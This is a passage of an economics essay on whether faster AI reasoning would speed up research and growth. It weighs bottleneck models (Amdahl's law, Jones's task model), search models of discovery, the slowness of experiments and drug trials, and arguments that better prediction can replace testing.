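This arithmetic applies to a fast researcher who sits idle during tests. Most would start another project instead, so doubling their speed would work partly like doubling their number. They would need more laboratory space and might well duplicate someone else's work, but they would know what they had already tried themselves.

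### Measuring the limit

Crowding is hard to distinguish from the growing difficulty of discovery in past data, because research effort and productivity rose together. To separate them, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, cheaper to train, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Researchers could then see at what group size additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

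The paper behind his report, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also tests whether past improvements to NanoGPT training work much better in combination than separately. If they do, people probably had to find them in sequence. If they work just as well separately, different teams could have found them all at the same time.

NanoGPT would favour large numbers of agents, because they can test a change quickly and everyone agrees on what counts as an improvement. If a thousand agents did little better than a hundred even there, it would be hard to expect a larger gain in drug development, where a single trial can take years. A large gain on NanoGPT would be much weaker evidence about drug development.

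## Thinking as one of several tasks in research

If thinking takes up half of a project's time, doubling its speed makes the project 1.33 times as fast. A year's work with six months of thinking in it then takes nine months. Infinitely fast thinking would still leave the other six months, so the project could never run more than twice as fast. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about programs that run on many processors at once but contain some steps that only one processor can do. *Amdahl's law* covers any share s of the time that becomes k times as fast:

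speed of the whole, compared with before = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

However large k gets, the result stays below 1 / (1 − s). In the battery project, thinking took 21% of the time, so even instant thinking would make the project only 27% faster. Doubling thinking speed gives a 12% gain, nearly half of that maximum.

Amdahl's law assumes that tasks happen one after another, although a chemist may well design the next cell while the last one is still being tested. Speeding up thinking that already happens during a test doesn't shorten the project. The law also assumes that the work stays the same. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Gustafson's law, a 1988 counterpoint that people can use faster tools to do more work in the same time. The chemist could still spend six months thinking but compare twice as many designs. The project would still take a year, but the battery would probably be better. How much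 better depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of tests, and Amdahl's law doesn't account for that.

### Dividing a research budget

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) adds the missing term with a model of a laboratory, a company or a whole field that has a fixed research budget and a long list of tasks. (Charles Jones, who devised the growth equation, is a different economist.) People can do all the tasks and machines can do some of them. Machines here include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. A machine takes over a task only if it gets at least as much done per dollar as a person would, and the laboratory divides its budget among the tasks to make the fastest progress it can.

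The rate of progress depends on a kind of average of the output r of each task:

rate of progress ∝ (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

The *complementarity parameter* θ determines the kind of average. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, at θ = 0 the geometric mean, and at θ = −1 the harmonic mean. Suppose two equally important tasks both start at 1, and one improves a hundredfold. The ordinary average rises to 50.5, the geometric mean to 10 and the harmonic mean to 1.98. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Benjamin Jones (2026) gives the example of an infinite improvement, which would still raise the harmonic mean only to 2. The more negative θ is, the more the slow tasks hold down the average.

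Now suppose that tasks with a share s of the budget become k times as productive, at the same price per hour. Once the laboratory has divided its money afresh, progress speeds up by this factor:

gain = (1 − s(1 − k^(−b)))^(−1/b), where b = θ / (θ − 1)

Jones sets θ to −1 in most of his examples, which makes b one half. For a doubling, k^(−b) is then 0.707. If s is one third, the outer bracket is 0.902 and progress is about 23% faster. If s is two thirds, progress is about 54% faster.

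Amdahl's law accounts for most of this gain. If the laboratory kept its spending on each task the same, the gains at θ = −1 would be exactly those of Amdahl's law, 20% and 50%, with shares of cost in place of shares of time. The remaining few percentage points come from moving money from the tasks that have become more productive to the slow ones.

Research budgets don't list thinking separately, so its share is a guess. Pay makes up about two thirds of research spending in American and OECD statistics. If all of this paid work were thinking, doubling thinking speed would make research 54% more productive. If half of it were thinking, and the rest were tasks such as running instruments, looking after animals and filling in forms, the gain would be 23%. In the growth equation with λ = 1 and β = 3, these gains would eventually raise the economy's productivity by 16% and 7%, compared with 26%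 for a doubling of research effort.

### Why the share of tasks matters more than skill

Jones also calculates that if machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, and those tasks made up a third of costs, progress would become 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law alone gives a factor of 1.5. Infinitely productive machines would cost almost nothing to run, so the laboratory could spend their third of the budget on the remaining tasks. That would raise spending on those tasks by half and give the second factor of 1.5.

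AI is only one of the machines used in research, and better software doesn't make a telescope's mirror larger. If AI does half of the machine tasks and the other machines stay as they are, the limit on how much AI can multiply growth drops to 1.44. Even an AI that nobody could improve any further would then raise a growth rate of 1% to only 1.44%.

The limits rise steeply once machines take over work that people now do. If they take over a quarter of the human tasks, progress can be up to 4 times as fast, and if they take over nine tenths, up to 225 times as fast. Both figures again assume that all the machines, including the telescopes, are infinitely good. The table below also applies Jones's formula to finite improvements. As in his examples, θ is −1, and machines start out doing half of all tasks and accounting for a third of the total cost.

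| Productivity of machines at their tasks | Progress if they take over no human tasks | A quarter of them | Half | Nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 1 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |
| doubled | 1.2 times | 1.6 times | 2.1 times | 3.8 times |
| 10 times | 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 4.1 times | 14 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 3.4 times | 6.8 times | 59 times |
| infinite | 2.25 times | 4 times | 9 times | 225 times |

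Making machines a hundred times better at the work they already do brings a laboratory the same gain as letting unimproved machines take over nine tenths of the human work. But a laboratory that has made the first change has almost nothing left to gain from better machines, while one that has made the second could still become a hundred times faster.

Improving a task makes further improvement of the same task less valuable. In Jones's model, a 1% rise in the machines' productivity speeds up progress by s%, where s is their current share of costs. This is one answer to Amodei's question of how much being smarter helps. At first s is a third, and doubling the machines' productivity speeds up progress by 23%. After a hundredfold improvement, the machines account for only about 5% of costs, and another doubling speeds up progress by less than 3%. When machines instead take over a human task,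 they remove one of the slow tasks that were holding everything else back.

Jones calculates that, with θ at −1, progress could become ten times as fast only if machines took over at least about half of the human tasks, however productive the machines were. If they took over 60% of those tasks, they would need to be about 100 times as productive as they are now, and if they took over 80%, only about 10 times. Amodei's data centre full of geniuses would therefore not speed up progress tenfold in any field where more than half of the human tasks can't be done on a computer.

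Taking over more tasks isn't enough by itself, though. In the example, machines start out getting four times as much done per dollar as people. If they took over every human task with the same advantage, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. If they got only as much done per dollar as people on those tasks, progress wouldn't speed up at all. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds something similar for AI research with a fixed stock of computers. The gains from greater efficiency are eventually limited by the tasks that only humans can do, but automating more tasks without greater efficiency just spreads the same computing power more thinly.

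The share of tasks is also hard to measure. Jones suggests using benchmarks such as PaperBench, which breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI he reports managed 21% of them, a 2025 figure that is already out of date. A more lasting problem is that a benchmark score is an ordinary average, as if θ were 1. Jones notes in his talk that 98% is an excellent mark in a mathematics test, but a rocket with 2% of its parts failing doesn't fly. The tasks an AI can't do may also be the expensive ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) mentions research "taste" as a possible reason humans could remain a bottleneck in AI research, and taste would probably take up very few lines on a list of tasks.

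### How much depends on θ

If θ is 0, the formula reduces to k^s, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. Slow tasks still hold research back, but there is no ceiling, because a laboratory can always get further by using more of whatever has become abundant. At the other extreme, each step forward needs a fixed amount of every task, so extra thinking cannot replace a missing experiment. The next table gives the results for several values of θ.

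| θ | Gain from a doubling, s = 1/3 | Gain from a doubling, s = 2/3 | Limit for infinite k, s = 1/3 | Limit for infinite k, s = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 59% | none | none |
| −0.25 | 25% | 57% | 7.6 times | 243 times |
| −0.43 | 24% | 56% | 3.9 times | 39 times |
| −1 | 23% | 54% | 2.25 times | 9 times |
| minus infinity | 20% | 50% | 1.5 times | 3 times |

For a doubling, the gain depends mainly on the share of research that speeds up. It hardly depends on θ, so someone who thinks bottlenecks are severe should expect nearly the same gain as someone who thinks they are mild. θ matters much more for very large speed-ups. If thinking is two thirds of costs and becomes a hundred times as productive, research speeds up about 22-fold with θ at 0 but only about 6-fold with θ at −1.

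The figure of −1 comes mainly from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, which estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Jones says θ seems to be negative in every field and is about −1 in the median field. But he acknowledges that the study varied the researchers, not the machines. A weak statistician may well hold back a team of good biologists, but that doesn't establish how much slow experiments limit the gains from faster thinking.

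In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) study the relation between people and equipment more directly, using American data on research labour and research capital from 1968 to 2019 and measuring output by patent applications. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is between 0.7 and 0.8. That corresponds to a θ between −0.43 and −0.25, so equipment and people are complements, but much weaker ones than in Jones's main case.

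Growiec and colleagues also conclude that research capital has been scarcer than research labour. Capital grew by 3.4% a year and labour by 2.1%, but labour also became about 1% a year more productive, and on average the effective supply of capital grew more slowly. On this view, ideas require better equipment to find, rather than simply getting harder to find. If that's right, doubling thinking speed would increase the input that was already less scarce. The capital figures are fairly rough, however, because they were estimated from national accounts of research investment, assuming that 15% of the stock wears out each year.

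The evidence for a θ of 0 comes from deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* estimates how easily computing power can replace researchers in two computer-vision tasks, and finds an elasticity of substitution very close to 1. The estimate relies on an approximation that is most accurate near 1, so it is better at ruling out small departures from that value than at measuring large ones. Computer vision is also an unusually favourable case for substitution, because its experiments run on computers. Substitution is probably harder in fields that have to raise mice for their experiments.

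Jones also argues from history. A statistics program takes seconds to run a regression with a million observations, which would take an economist a lifetime by hand. Analysing data is a large part of economists' work, yet he doesn't think that understanding of the economy has advanced ten times faster since such programs arrived. Telescopes and microscopes improve on the human eye almost without limit, but astronomers and biologists still struggle with basic problems. His main recent example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape but leaves most of the steps in designing a drug still to do.

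These examples show that a huge improvement in one task needn't transform a field, but they aren't strong evidence for a θ of −1 in particular. Suppose that calculation used to account for 5% of the cost of economic research and became a million times cheaper. With θ at −1, economics would advance 11% faster. With θ at 0, it would advance twice as fast, which is still far from a revolution. As Jones says himself, it is hard to know how to measure progress in economics, so its pace could have doubled without anyone being sure.

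His argument from mistakes has a similar gap. Many projects fail completely when one critical step fails, which is good evidence that θ is no higher than 0. But θ could still be exactly 0, since a geometric mean is zero whenever one of the numbers in it is zero.

The economist Bronwyn Hall (2025) raises a different problem in a published comment on Jones's paper. As Jones reports it, computers radically improved some of the central tasks in particle physics, but people went on doing a large share of the important work. One explanation is that new tools create new tasks for people. When a detector records far more collisions, for instance, people have to decide which ones to keep. The list of tasks in the model is fixed, so an estimate of how many of them AI can take over today may understate the work that will remain. But new tools can also make old tasks unnecessary, as the battery predictions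 did with most of the testing, and then the estimate would overstate it.

### What research spends its money on

Since the gain from a doubling depends mostly on s, differences between fields should matter more than the exact value of θ. Jones's figure of one third for machines covers all non-labour research spending, including buildings and materials. Equipment alone is a much smaller share, at least in universities. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* reports that American universities spend about 4% of their direct research budgets on capital equipment and software. In science and engineering, the share was around 6% in 2020, but it was 14% in chemistry and 15% in physics and materials science.

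With θ at −1, infinitely good equipment would speed up progress by just 13% if equipment makes up 6% of costs, and by 38% if it makes up 15%. These limits are low because they assume that the equipment keeps doing the same tasks as before. They are a poor guide to the effect of an AI system that takes over work from researchers, whose pay is a much larger share of costs.

For deep learning, the same study estimates that a laboratory should spend between 29% and 44% of its budget on computing. It calculates this range from how much computing and researchers each contribute to results, not from what laboratories actually spent. At a 44% share, doubling the productivity of computing would speed up progress by about 32%, again with θ at −1.

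If deep learning spread through the rest of research, the study predicts that American productivity growth would rise from its 1948–2021 average of 1.2% a year to between 2.1% and 2.4%. Unlike a one-off speed-up, greater reliance on computers would let a growing economy keep research growing faster by buying more of them, because the number of computers can grow much faster than the number of scientists. This prediction depends heavily on θ being 0. If computers and scientists were closer complements, each extra computer would add less as computers outnumbered the people able to use them, and the share of spending on computing would fall.

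Faster thinking would help most in a field like pure mathematics, and far less in drug development. If thinking made up 95% of the costs of pure mathematics, doubling thinking speed would make research there 92% faster with θ at −1, which is close to the proportional gain assumed in the boldest forecasts.

Cost shares can be misleading when a task is slow but cheap. A battery on a test rack mostly needs electricity and space, so testing might take 20% of a project's budget but 79% of its time. If thinking made up the other 80% of the cost, the cost-based formula would predict a gain of 71% from doubling thinking speed, but the project would run only 12% faster. A company with many independent batteries to develop could spend the savings on more projects and might get close to 71% more results per dollar, but the savings can't shorten a series of tests that each depend on the one before.

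## What experiments supply and why they take time

Experiments, broadly defined to include field observations and clinical trials, supply information that existing data do not contain. Two chemists who have read the same papers can still disagree about whether a new battery cell will last 250 cycles or 1,700. If both forecasts fit every measurement so far, someone has to charge and discharge the cell to find out, because more reading or intelligence won't settle the matter. Better thinking can get more out of old data than people have managed so far, but only until the remaining answers all fit the data equally well.

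### Research as a series of draws

Economists have built this into growth models by treating research as a search. Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, took the idea from sugarcane breeding. Breeders grow thousands of seedlings, test them and keep the best. Each seedling is a random draw from the distribution of possible varieties. Farmers plant only the best variety found so far, so a new draw raises yields only if it is better than that variety.

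Suppose that yields exceed some minimum by one tonne on average and follow an exponential distribution, in which high values become steadily rarer. The best of n trials then exceeds the minimum by an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n tonnes. That is 2.9 tonnes for 10 trials, 3.6 for 20, 5.2 for 100 and 5.9 for 200. Each doubling adds about 0.7 tonnes, but going from 100 trials to 200 takes ten times as many extra trials as going from 10 to 20.

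Breeders in Barbados had the same problem. A programme of random crosses produced ten important varieties between 1902 and 1912 but only one between 1914 and 1928. By the 1930s, it was testing 13,000 seedlings for each success. In 1929 the same station began crossing parents chosen for particular traits. It needed 1,800 seedlings for each of the first five successes and 2,700 for each of the next nine. At first, knowing which parents to cross was as useful as testing seven times as many seedlings, but the new method also soon began to need more seedlings per success.

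Evenson and Kislev describe basic research as work that improves the distribution being searched or finds a new one. If basic research advances at a constant pace and the number of trials stays the same, technology in use eventually improves at the same pace. Extra trials narrow the gap between what people know and what they use, but they don't change the long-run pace. A search is never exhausted for good, because breeders stop when the expected gain no longer covers the cost of another trial, and they would resume if trials became cheaper.

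A laboratory that can test 50 candidate materials a year, each with a 2% chance of being good enough, will find one success a year on average. If faster thinking lengthens its list of candidates from 1,000 to 2,000, the list will last 40 years instead of 20, but the laboratory will still average one success a year. Doubling the number of tests would raise that average to two. More thinking would help if it produced better candidates or identified the promising ones, since raising the success rate from 2% to 4% would also double the successes.

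This example keeps the standard for success fixed. In the search models, a new technique has to beat every earlier one, so successes become rarer. Charles Jones (2022) shows in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that after K draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. Similarly, in a stable climate, today is as likely as any earlier day to be the hottest so far. After ten years and 500 tests, the laboratory's next 50 tests have a 1 in 11 chance of producing a new best material. If it ran 100 tests instead, the chance would be 1 in 6. If it had a longer list but still ran 50 tests, the chance would remain 1 in 11.

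### From draws to the growth equation

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) uses this kind of search to explain why research employment in the United States rose sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. In the model, researchers draw from a fixed distribution, so each patentable improvement takes more draws than the last.

For productivity to keep growing at a steady rate, the distribution has to be a Pareto distribution, at least among the best techniques. In that distribution, the chance of drawing a technique at least x times as productive as the minimum is 1/x^β, and the best of K draws is roughly proportional to K^(1/β). If researchers make S draws a year, it follows that:

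growth rate of A = S / (β × K) = constant × S / A^β

This is the growth equation with a duplication exponent of 1. Here the difficulty exponent β measures how much rarer techniques become as they get more productive. If β is 3, techniques twice as productive are eight times as rare.

The derivation also implies that S has to count only techniques that have been evaluated, because a draw includes finding out how good a technique is. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, an earlier version of the theory, assumes that researchers have ideas at a fixed rate and know the quality of each one immediately. The number of draws therefore rises with the number of researchers. If AI multiplied the amount of reasoning but not the amount of testing, research effort would appear to rise sharply while S hardly changed.

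Jones doubts that the best techniques need to follow a Pareto distribution. Many familiar distributions have thinner tails, so extremely good draws are much rarer. With an exponential distribution, even if the number of draws grows at a constant rate, the best draw improves by only a constant amount each period, so productivity growth slows. Jones avoids this slowdown by treating ideas as recipes that combine ingredients. N ingredients can make 2^N recipes, since each can be included or left out, so adding one ingredient doubles the number of recipes. Each doubling improves the best recipe by about the same amount, so productivity grows as fast as the number of ingredients.

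Jones recounts that the economist George Akerlof once asked Paul Romer whether most combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream", that is, useless. In Jones's model, useless recipes do no harm, because people use only the best one they have found. But they have to evaluate recipes to find it, and going from 20 ingredients to 21 adds about a million new ones, too many to test one at a time. The model therefore depends on some way to judge huge numbers of combinations together. Where each combination needs its own physical test, the model gives little reason to expect growth from a longer list of ingredients.

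The two theories also make different predictions about patents, because Kortum's implies a constant flow of valuable new ideas and Jones's implies a rising one. Kortum pointed to decades of flat patenting by American inventors, but Jones finds that patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially. This evidence favours Jones's account of how large the typical new idea is, but it does little to explain how researchers manage to evaluate so many recipes.

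### A model in which theory guides the trials

*Basic Research and Prosperity* (van Bochove, 2012) presents a growth model in which experiments are again draws from a Pareto distribution. In the model, the total number of experiments so far, which van Bochove calls the experimental mass, affects growth differently at different stages of development.

In early farming societies, people tried things more or less at random and kept what worked. Productivity rose slowly with the experimental mass, and only if the population was growing. Countries catching up with richer ones can rely on existing science. Once they have experimented enough at one level of technology, they can stop trying anything worse, and their growth accelerates. Van Bochove identifies this stage with the double-digit growth of countries such as China.

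Advanced economies have no such store of ready-made science. They need basic research to learn which experiments to avoid. Van Bochove's example is alchemy. People kept trying to make gold despite repeated failures, and gave up only when chemistry explained why it could not work. According to van Bochove, Newton spent more years on alchemy than on his discoveries about light and gravity.

In this model, therefore, a new level of technology becomes usable only after people have done enough experiments and then worked out the theory. As the economy grows, it can afford to do experiments faster, but the delay between getting results and explaining them lengthens, which keeps growth steady. Because the speed of thinking limits growth, faster thinking raises growth permanently. In one of van Bochove's examples, doubling the rate of learning in basic research from 5% to 10% a year raises growth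 in income per person from 1.9% to 2.7%.

That is an increase of about two fifths, much more than the search models give for extra thinking without extra tests. The result depends on the assumption that once a field has enough experimental results to start from, basic research is short of people, not instruments. This assumption fits Einstein's work on relativity, one of van Bochove's examples, much better than it fits most of biology. The learning rates are also illustrative, not measured.

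### Four reasons why tests are slow

Some experiments are slow because researchers have to wait for cells to grow or batteries to wear out. The geneticist Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, adds that breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and that some mouse models of disease give no useful reading until the animals are old. Kelly's attack on "thinkism" was mostly about such delays. More money barely shortens them. Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign instead of the final outcome, but they have to know that the sign is reliable, and they usually learn this by waiting for the outcome at least once.

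Other delays come from steps that have to be done in order. A large drug trial needs a dose determined by an earlier trial. When an experiment fails, researchers have to change the procedure and start again. Extra laboratories don't shorten this sequence, but a company can start the next step early and risk having to discard the work.

Facilities are often scarce too. Particle accelerators and telescopes have limited hours, shared sequencing machines have waiting lists, and trials compete for suitable patients. More money can shorten many of these queues, though adding a second telescope takes much longer than adding a second sequencing machine. Robots can also run some laboratories day and night. The computer scientist DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, expects such laboratories to help most where researchers can standardise their samples and procedures,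 and less where they depend on large facilities, fieldwork or events that happen only once.

Finally, rules and approvals slow research. Blekhman lists ethics reviews for human and animal studies, safety approvals for dangerous microbes, and contracts between universities over data and materials, each of which can take many months. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, and some applications are rejected. People set these timelines and could change them. AI could draft the forms and help officials read them, but a committee that meets monthly would keep doing so unless someone changed its schedule.

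Real projects mix all four causes, so it is easy to mistake time spent waiting in a queue for time the biology requires. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. The company also built its own animal facility, had its procedures approved in advance and kept vets on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from the laboratory, not the AI. The case suggests that much of the usual wait before a first result is avoidable. However, researchers can't learn from one day of mouse data whether a drug slows a disease that takes years to develop.

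### Ten years for a drug

Drug development has some of the best records of experimental delay. Companies usually test a new drug for safety in a small phase I trial, look for signs that it works in phase II and confirm them with many more patients in phase III. For 2011 to 2020, *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives these average times for successful drugs:

| Step | Years |
|---|---|
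| Phase I | 2.3 |
| Phase II | 3.6 |
| Phase III | 3.3 |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 |
| Total | 10.5 |

The total has not fallen much since. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), an article by an executive at IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, puts clinical development at 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, the last of which equals the 2022 peak. Enrolling patients also took longer, at 16.3 months in 2025 compared with 14.9 in 2024. These industry-wide figures cover programmes that began many years earlier, so they provide almost no evidence about what the latest AI can do.

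The gaps between trials look like the easiest target for faster thinking, because companies spend them analysing results, deciding whether to continue and planning the next trial. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) reports that these gaps added 17 months to a typical programme in 2024, down from 32 months in 2022. It puts the whole programme at 9.3 years, slightly more than the later estimate for 2024. Without any gaps, clinical development would have been about 18% faster. But the gaps grew by three months in 2025, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

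Still, biology does not fix development time at ten years. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* covers a decade of medicines registered in the European Union and reports a median clinical development time of 7.3 years. The fastest were the COVID-19 vaccines from Janssen and from BioNTech and Pfizer, which took eight months each. The slowest was the antibiotic oritavancin, which took 223 months, or more than 18 years. An earlier applicant had withdrawn its application, and the manufacturer had to change the production process several times. The vaccines had unusual advantages, including enormous budgets and an epidemic that quickly infected enough people to show whether they worked. Even with the same budget, a drug meant to prevent dementia over ten years would still need most of that time.

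Estimates of the cost of developing a drug vary with the companies studied. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* compares two well-known estimates. Public data on 63 drugs, mostly from small and medium-sized companies, gave a median of $985 million per drug and a mean of $1.34 billion. Confidential data from ten large companies gave a mean of about $2.8 billion. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* reports that the cost per drug at large companies rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025.

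Only about one in ten drugs that enter phase I wins approval, and failures account for roughly three quarters of the cost, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. If two in ten succeeded, the same number of trials would yield twice as many approved drugs, even with no trial running faster. Better choices about what to test could therefore achieve far more than closing the gaps between trials.

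Even so, the long-run record is discouraging. In an essay for the OECD, Scannell writes that the tools of drug research improved between 1950 and 2010 at rates like those of computer chips, and that DNA sequencing improved even faster. Over the same 60 years, the number of new drugs American regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell roughly a hundredfold, halving about every nine years. Scannell and colleagues named this *Eroom's law*, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

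The search models offer a plausible explanation. Companies became far better at producing and screening candidates, but the decisive test is still a trial in patients, and a new drug has to compete with a growing stock of effective older ones. Stricter safety rules also contributed, so a shortage of tests doesn't explain the whole fall. The decline may have stopped. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of more than 80,000 trials from 2012 to 2023, finds that efficiency has recently stabilised, though at a cost of over $3.5 billion per new drug. Still, Eroom's law shows that vastly better tools in the early stages need not bring proportionally more medicines.

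### The scarcity inversion

DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, asks what would limit science if AI became better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly everything a computer can do. His answer is a *scarcity inversion*, in which reasoning becomes plentiful and four other things become scarce in comparison.

- *Selection* is deciding which questions and proposals deserve attention.
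- *Physical access* is getting the experiment, measurement or observation that a proposal needs.
- *Validation* is working out which claims the evidence supports, and how firmly.
- *Institutional choice* is deciding whether to act on those claims, and who answers for the decision.

"Would Doubling Research Speed Double Economic Growth?" gives the example of a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut them to 40. The programme makes six, but the instrument schedule has room to measure only two. Researchers then have to check the measurements against calibration records and each sample's history before they can call either material a success. If the agents proposed 20,000 compositions, the programme could still measure only two.

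DeBardeleben expects the inversion to arrive first in mathematics and software, where work doesn't have to wait for physical experiments. In mathematics, the scarce resource is formal checking and independent review of the results that AI produces in bulk. He also warns that efficient selection is risky because every project on a list can look sensible while all of them rest on the same mistaken assumption, and testing only the favourites may never reveal it. He therefore wants facilities to reserve some time for experiments that could prove the whole programme wrong.

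He also considers the serious objection that capable machines should make selection and validation easier too, since both consist largely of reasoning. He replies that reasoning still can't supply a measurement nobody has made, or the authority and public legitimacy that an institution brings to a decision.

Selection matters so much in his example because the instrument has only two places. With room for all 40 materials, nobody would need to choose well. Much of validation is checking calculations and records, which AI could do. The rest often means repeating the measurement or taking it in a different way, which again requires physical access. So the four scarcities probably reduce to two, tests and accountable decisions. DeBardeleben's employer has plenty of both to offer, and he argues that national laboratories would become more valuable in such a world, but the point about measurements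 holds regardless of that interest.

The need for accountable decisions is a weaker reason to expect delay, because people can change who decides and how quickly. A drug regulator could have AI analyse an application in an afternoon instead of spending most of the present 1.3 years on it. Officials would still have to decide how much risk to patients is acceptable and answer for it if they were wrong, but those decisions need not take a year.

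## How far better thinking can replace experiments

A laboratory that can measure only two samples will learn more if it picks the right two. It may not need to measure either if someone can work out the answer from old data. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the fullest case for this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, so they care how quickly such an AI could develop new technology.

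They accept that minds a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't produce technology a thousand times faster, because slow tests would still hold them up. But they think such minds could use spare thinking to shorten or avoid many of the tests:

- reread old observations that may already contain the answer
- find a faster test that is just as reliable
- run many quick, rough tests at once instead of one slow, careful test
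- combine several tests in one experiment and untangle the results afterwards
- build something that works whichever theory is right, and skip the test

### Answers in old data

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. In 1919, astronomers photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse and found that the sun bent their light as Einstein had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares put the wait for this test at eight years, but they say it did not delay any real progress. The theory already explained a feature of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. Scientists gave this little weight because the observations were older than the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares think people need to discount older observations to guard against hindsight and cheating, but that a good enough reasoner would not need to.

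The eight years presumably run from 1911, when Einstein first calculated the bending and got half the right figure. He corrected it in 1915 by completing the theory, before anyone had managed to measure the effect. This helps their case, since thought alone fixed the mistake. But Einstein could do without new data partly because astronomers had already collected so much, including the more than a century of observations that revealed the oddity in Mercury's orbit.

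Yudkowsky and Soares add that a civilisation with spacecraft could have tested relativity in less than a day, using clocks on satellites. The test would be that quick only once the civilisation had developed both spacecraft and very accurate clocks. Quick tests often depend on equipment that took decades to develop for other reasons.

*Think Twice* (2013), an early blog reply to Kevin Kelly's essay on "thinkism", collects cases of people overlooking what was already available to them. The ancient Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first famous flight was in 1783. The post also describes a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, as evidence that a good mind needs surprisingly little information. I find this example less convincing than the balloon, because people who recognise Napoleon from 42 pixels have already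 seen many better pictures of him, while a biologist studying an unknown disease has no comparable knowledge to draw on.

*Think Twice* responds to Kelly's main example, ageing, by arguing that doctors might not need to understand how cells age if they could repair the damage faster than it builds up. That might well reduce the number of experiments, but researchers would still have to test the repairs in people.

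### Choosing what to test

Even when old data can't settle a question, they can show which experiments to try first. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, model this as a *prioritized search*. A person or an AI system estimates each candidate's chance of success. The laboratory then tests the candidates in order, starting with the most promising, until one succeeds or the next one's chance is too low to justify the cost of a test.

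Suppose a drug company has ten candidate molecules, and a test costs 2.5% of what a success is worth. If the company can't tell the molecules apart, each has a 5% chance of success, so it is worth testing them one at a time until one succeeds or all ten have failed. The company finds a success 40% of the time and runs 8 tests on average.

Better predictions might give the best five molecules chances of 20%, 10%, 7%, 5% and 3%, and the others 2% or less. These chances add up to the same total as before, but the company stops after five tests at most. It still finds a success 38% of the time, using 3.8 tests on average. The share of tests that succeed doubles from 5% to 10%, so a company with plenty of other molecules to try could find twice as many drugs with the same equipment.

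Faster thinking can replace experiments only if it leads to better predictions of which ones will succeed. If 5% of tests succeed now, even perfect predictions could raise successes per test at most 20-fold. About one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval, so perfect predictions would yield about ten times as many approved drugs from the same number of trials. Each drug would still spend years in trials, unless regulators came to trust the predictions enough to require less testing in patients.

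In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) calculate scientific productivity by multiplying four factors: how well a team finds questions, ideas and designs, and how many tests each scientist can run. Doubling the success rate of designs therefore doubles productivity, and doubling the number of tests as well quadruples it. Better predictions make each test more valuable, which is a reason to build more laboratories. In an earlier paper, Agrawal and colleagues warn that without more laboratories, much of the gain from AI may never appear.

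### Predicting the right thing

The company in the example knows each molecule's true chance of success. In practice, early-stage drug researchers mostly predict something else, such as how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, and hope that this indicates how well it will work in patients. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, call the strength of this link *predictive validity* and measure it as the correlation between candidates' scores on an early test and their final results. At a correlation of 1, the test ranks the candidates correctly, and at 0 it is useless.

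They find that in a search for rare successes, a change of 0.1 in this correlation often matters more than a tenfold change in the number of candidates screened. If scores and results both follow a bell curve, the top-scoring candidate's expected result is its score multiplied by the correlation. The top score averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean among 1,000 candidates and 3.85 among 10,000, so screening ten times as many candidates raises the top score by less than a fifth. The table shows how far above average the winner's actual result is expected to be, in standard deviations.

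| Candidates screened | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.94 | 2.43 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 2.31 | 2.89 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 3.65 |

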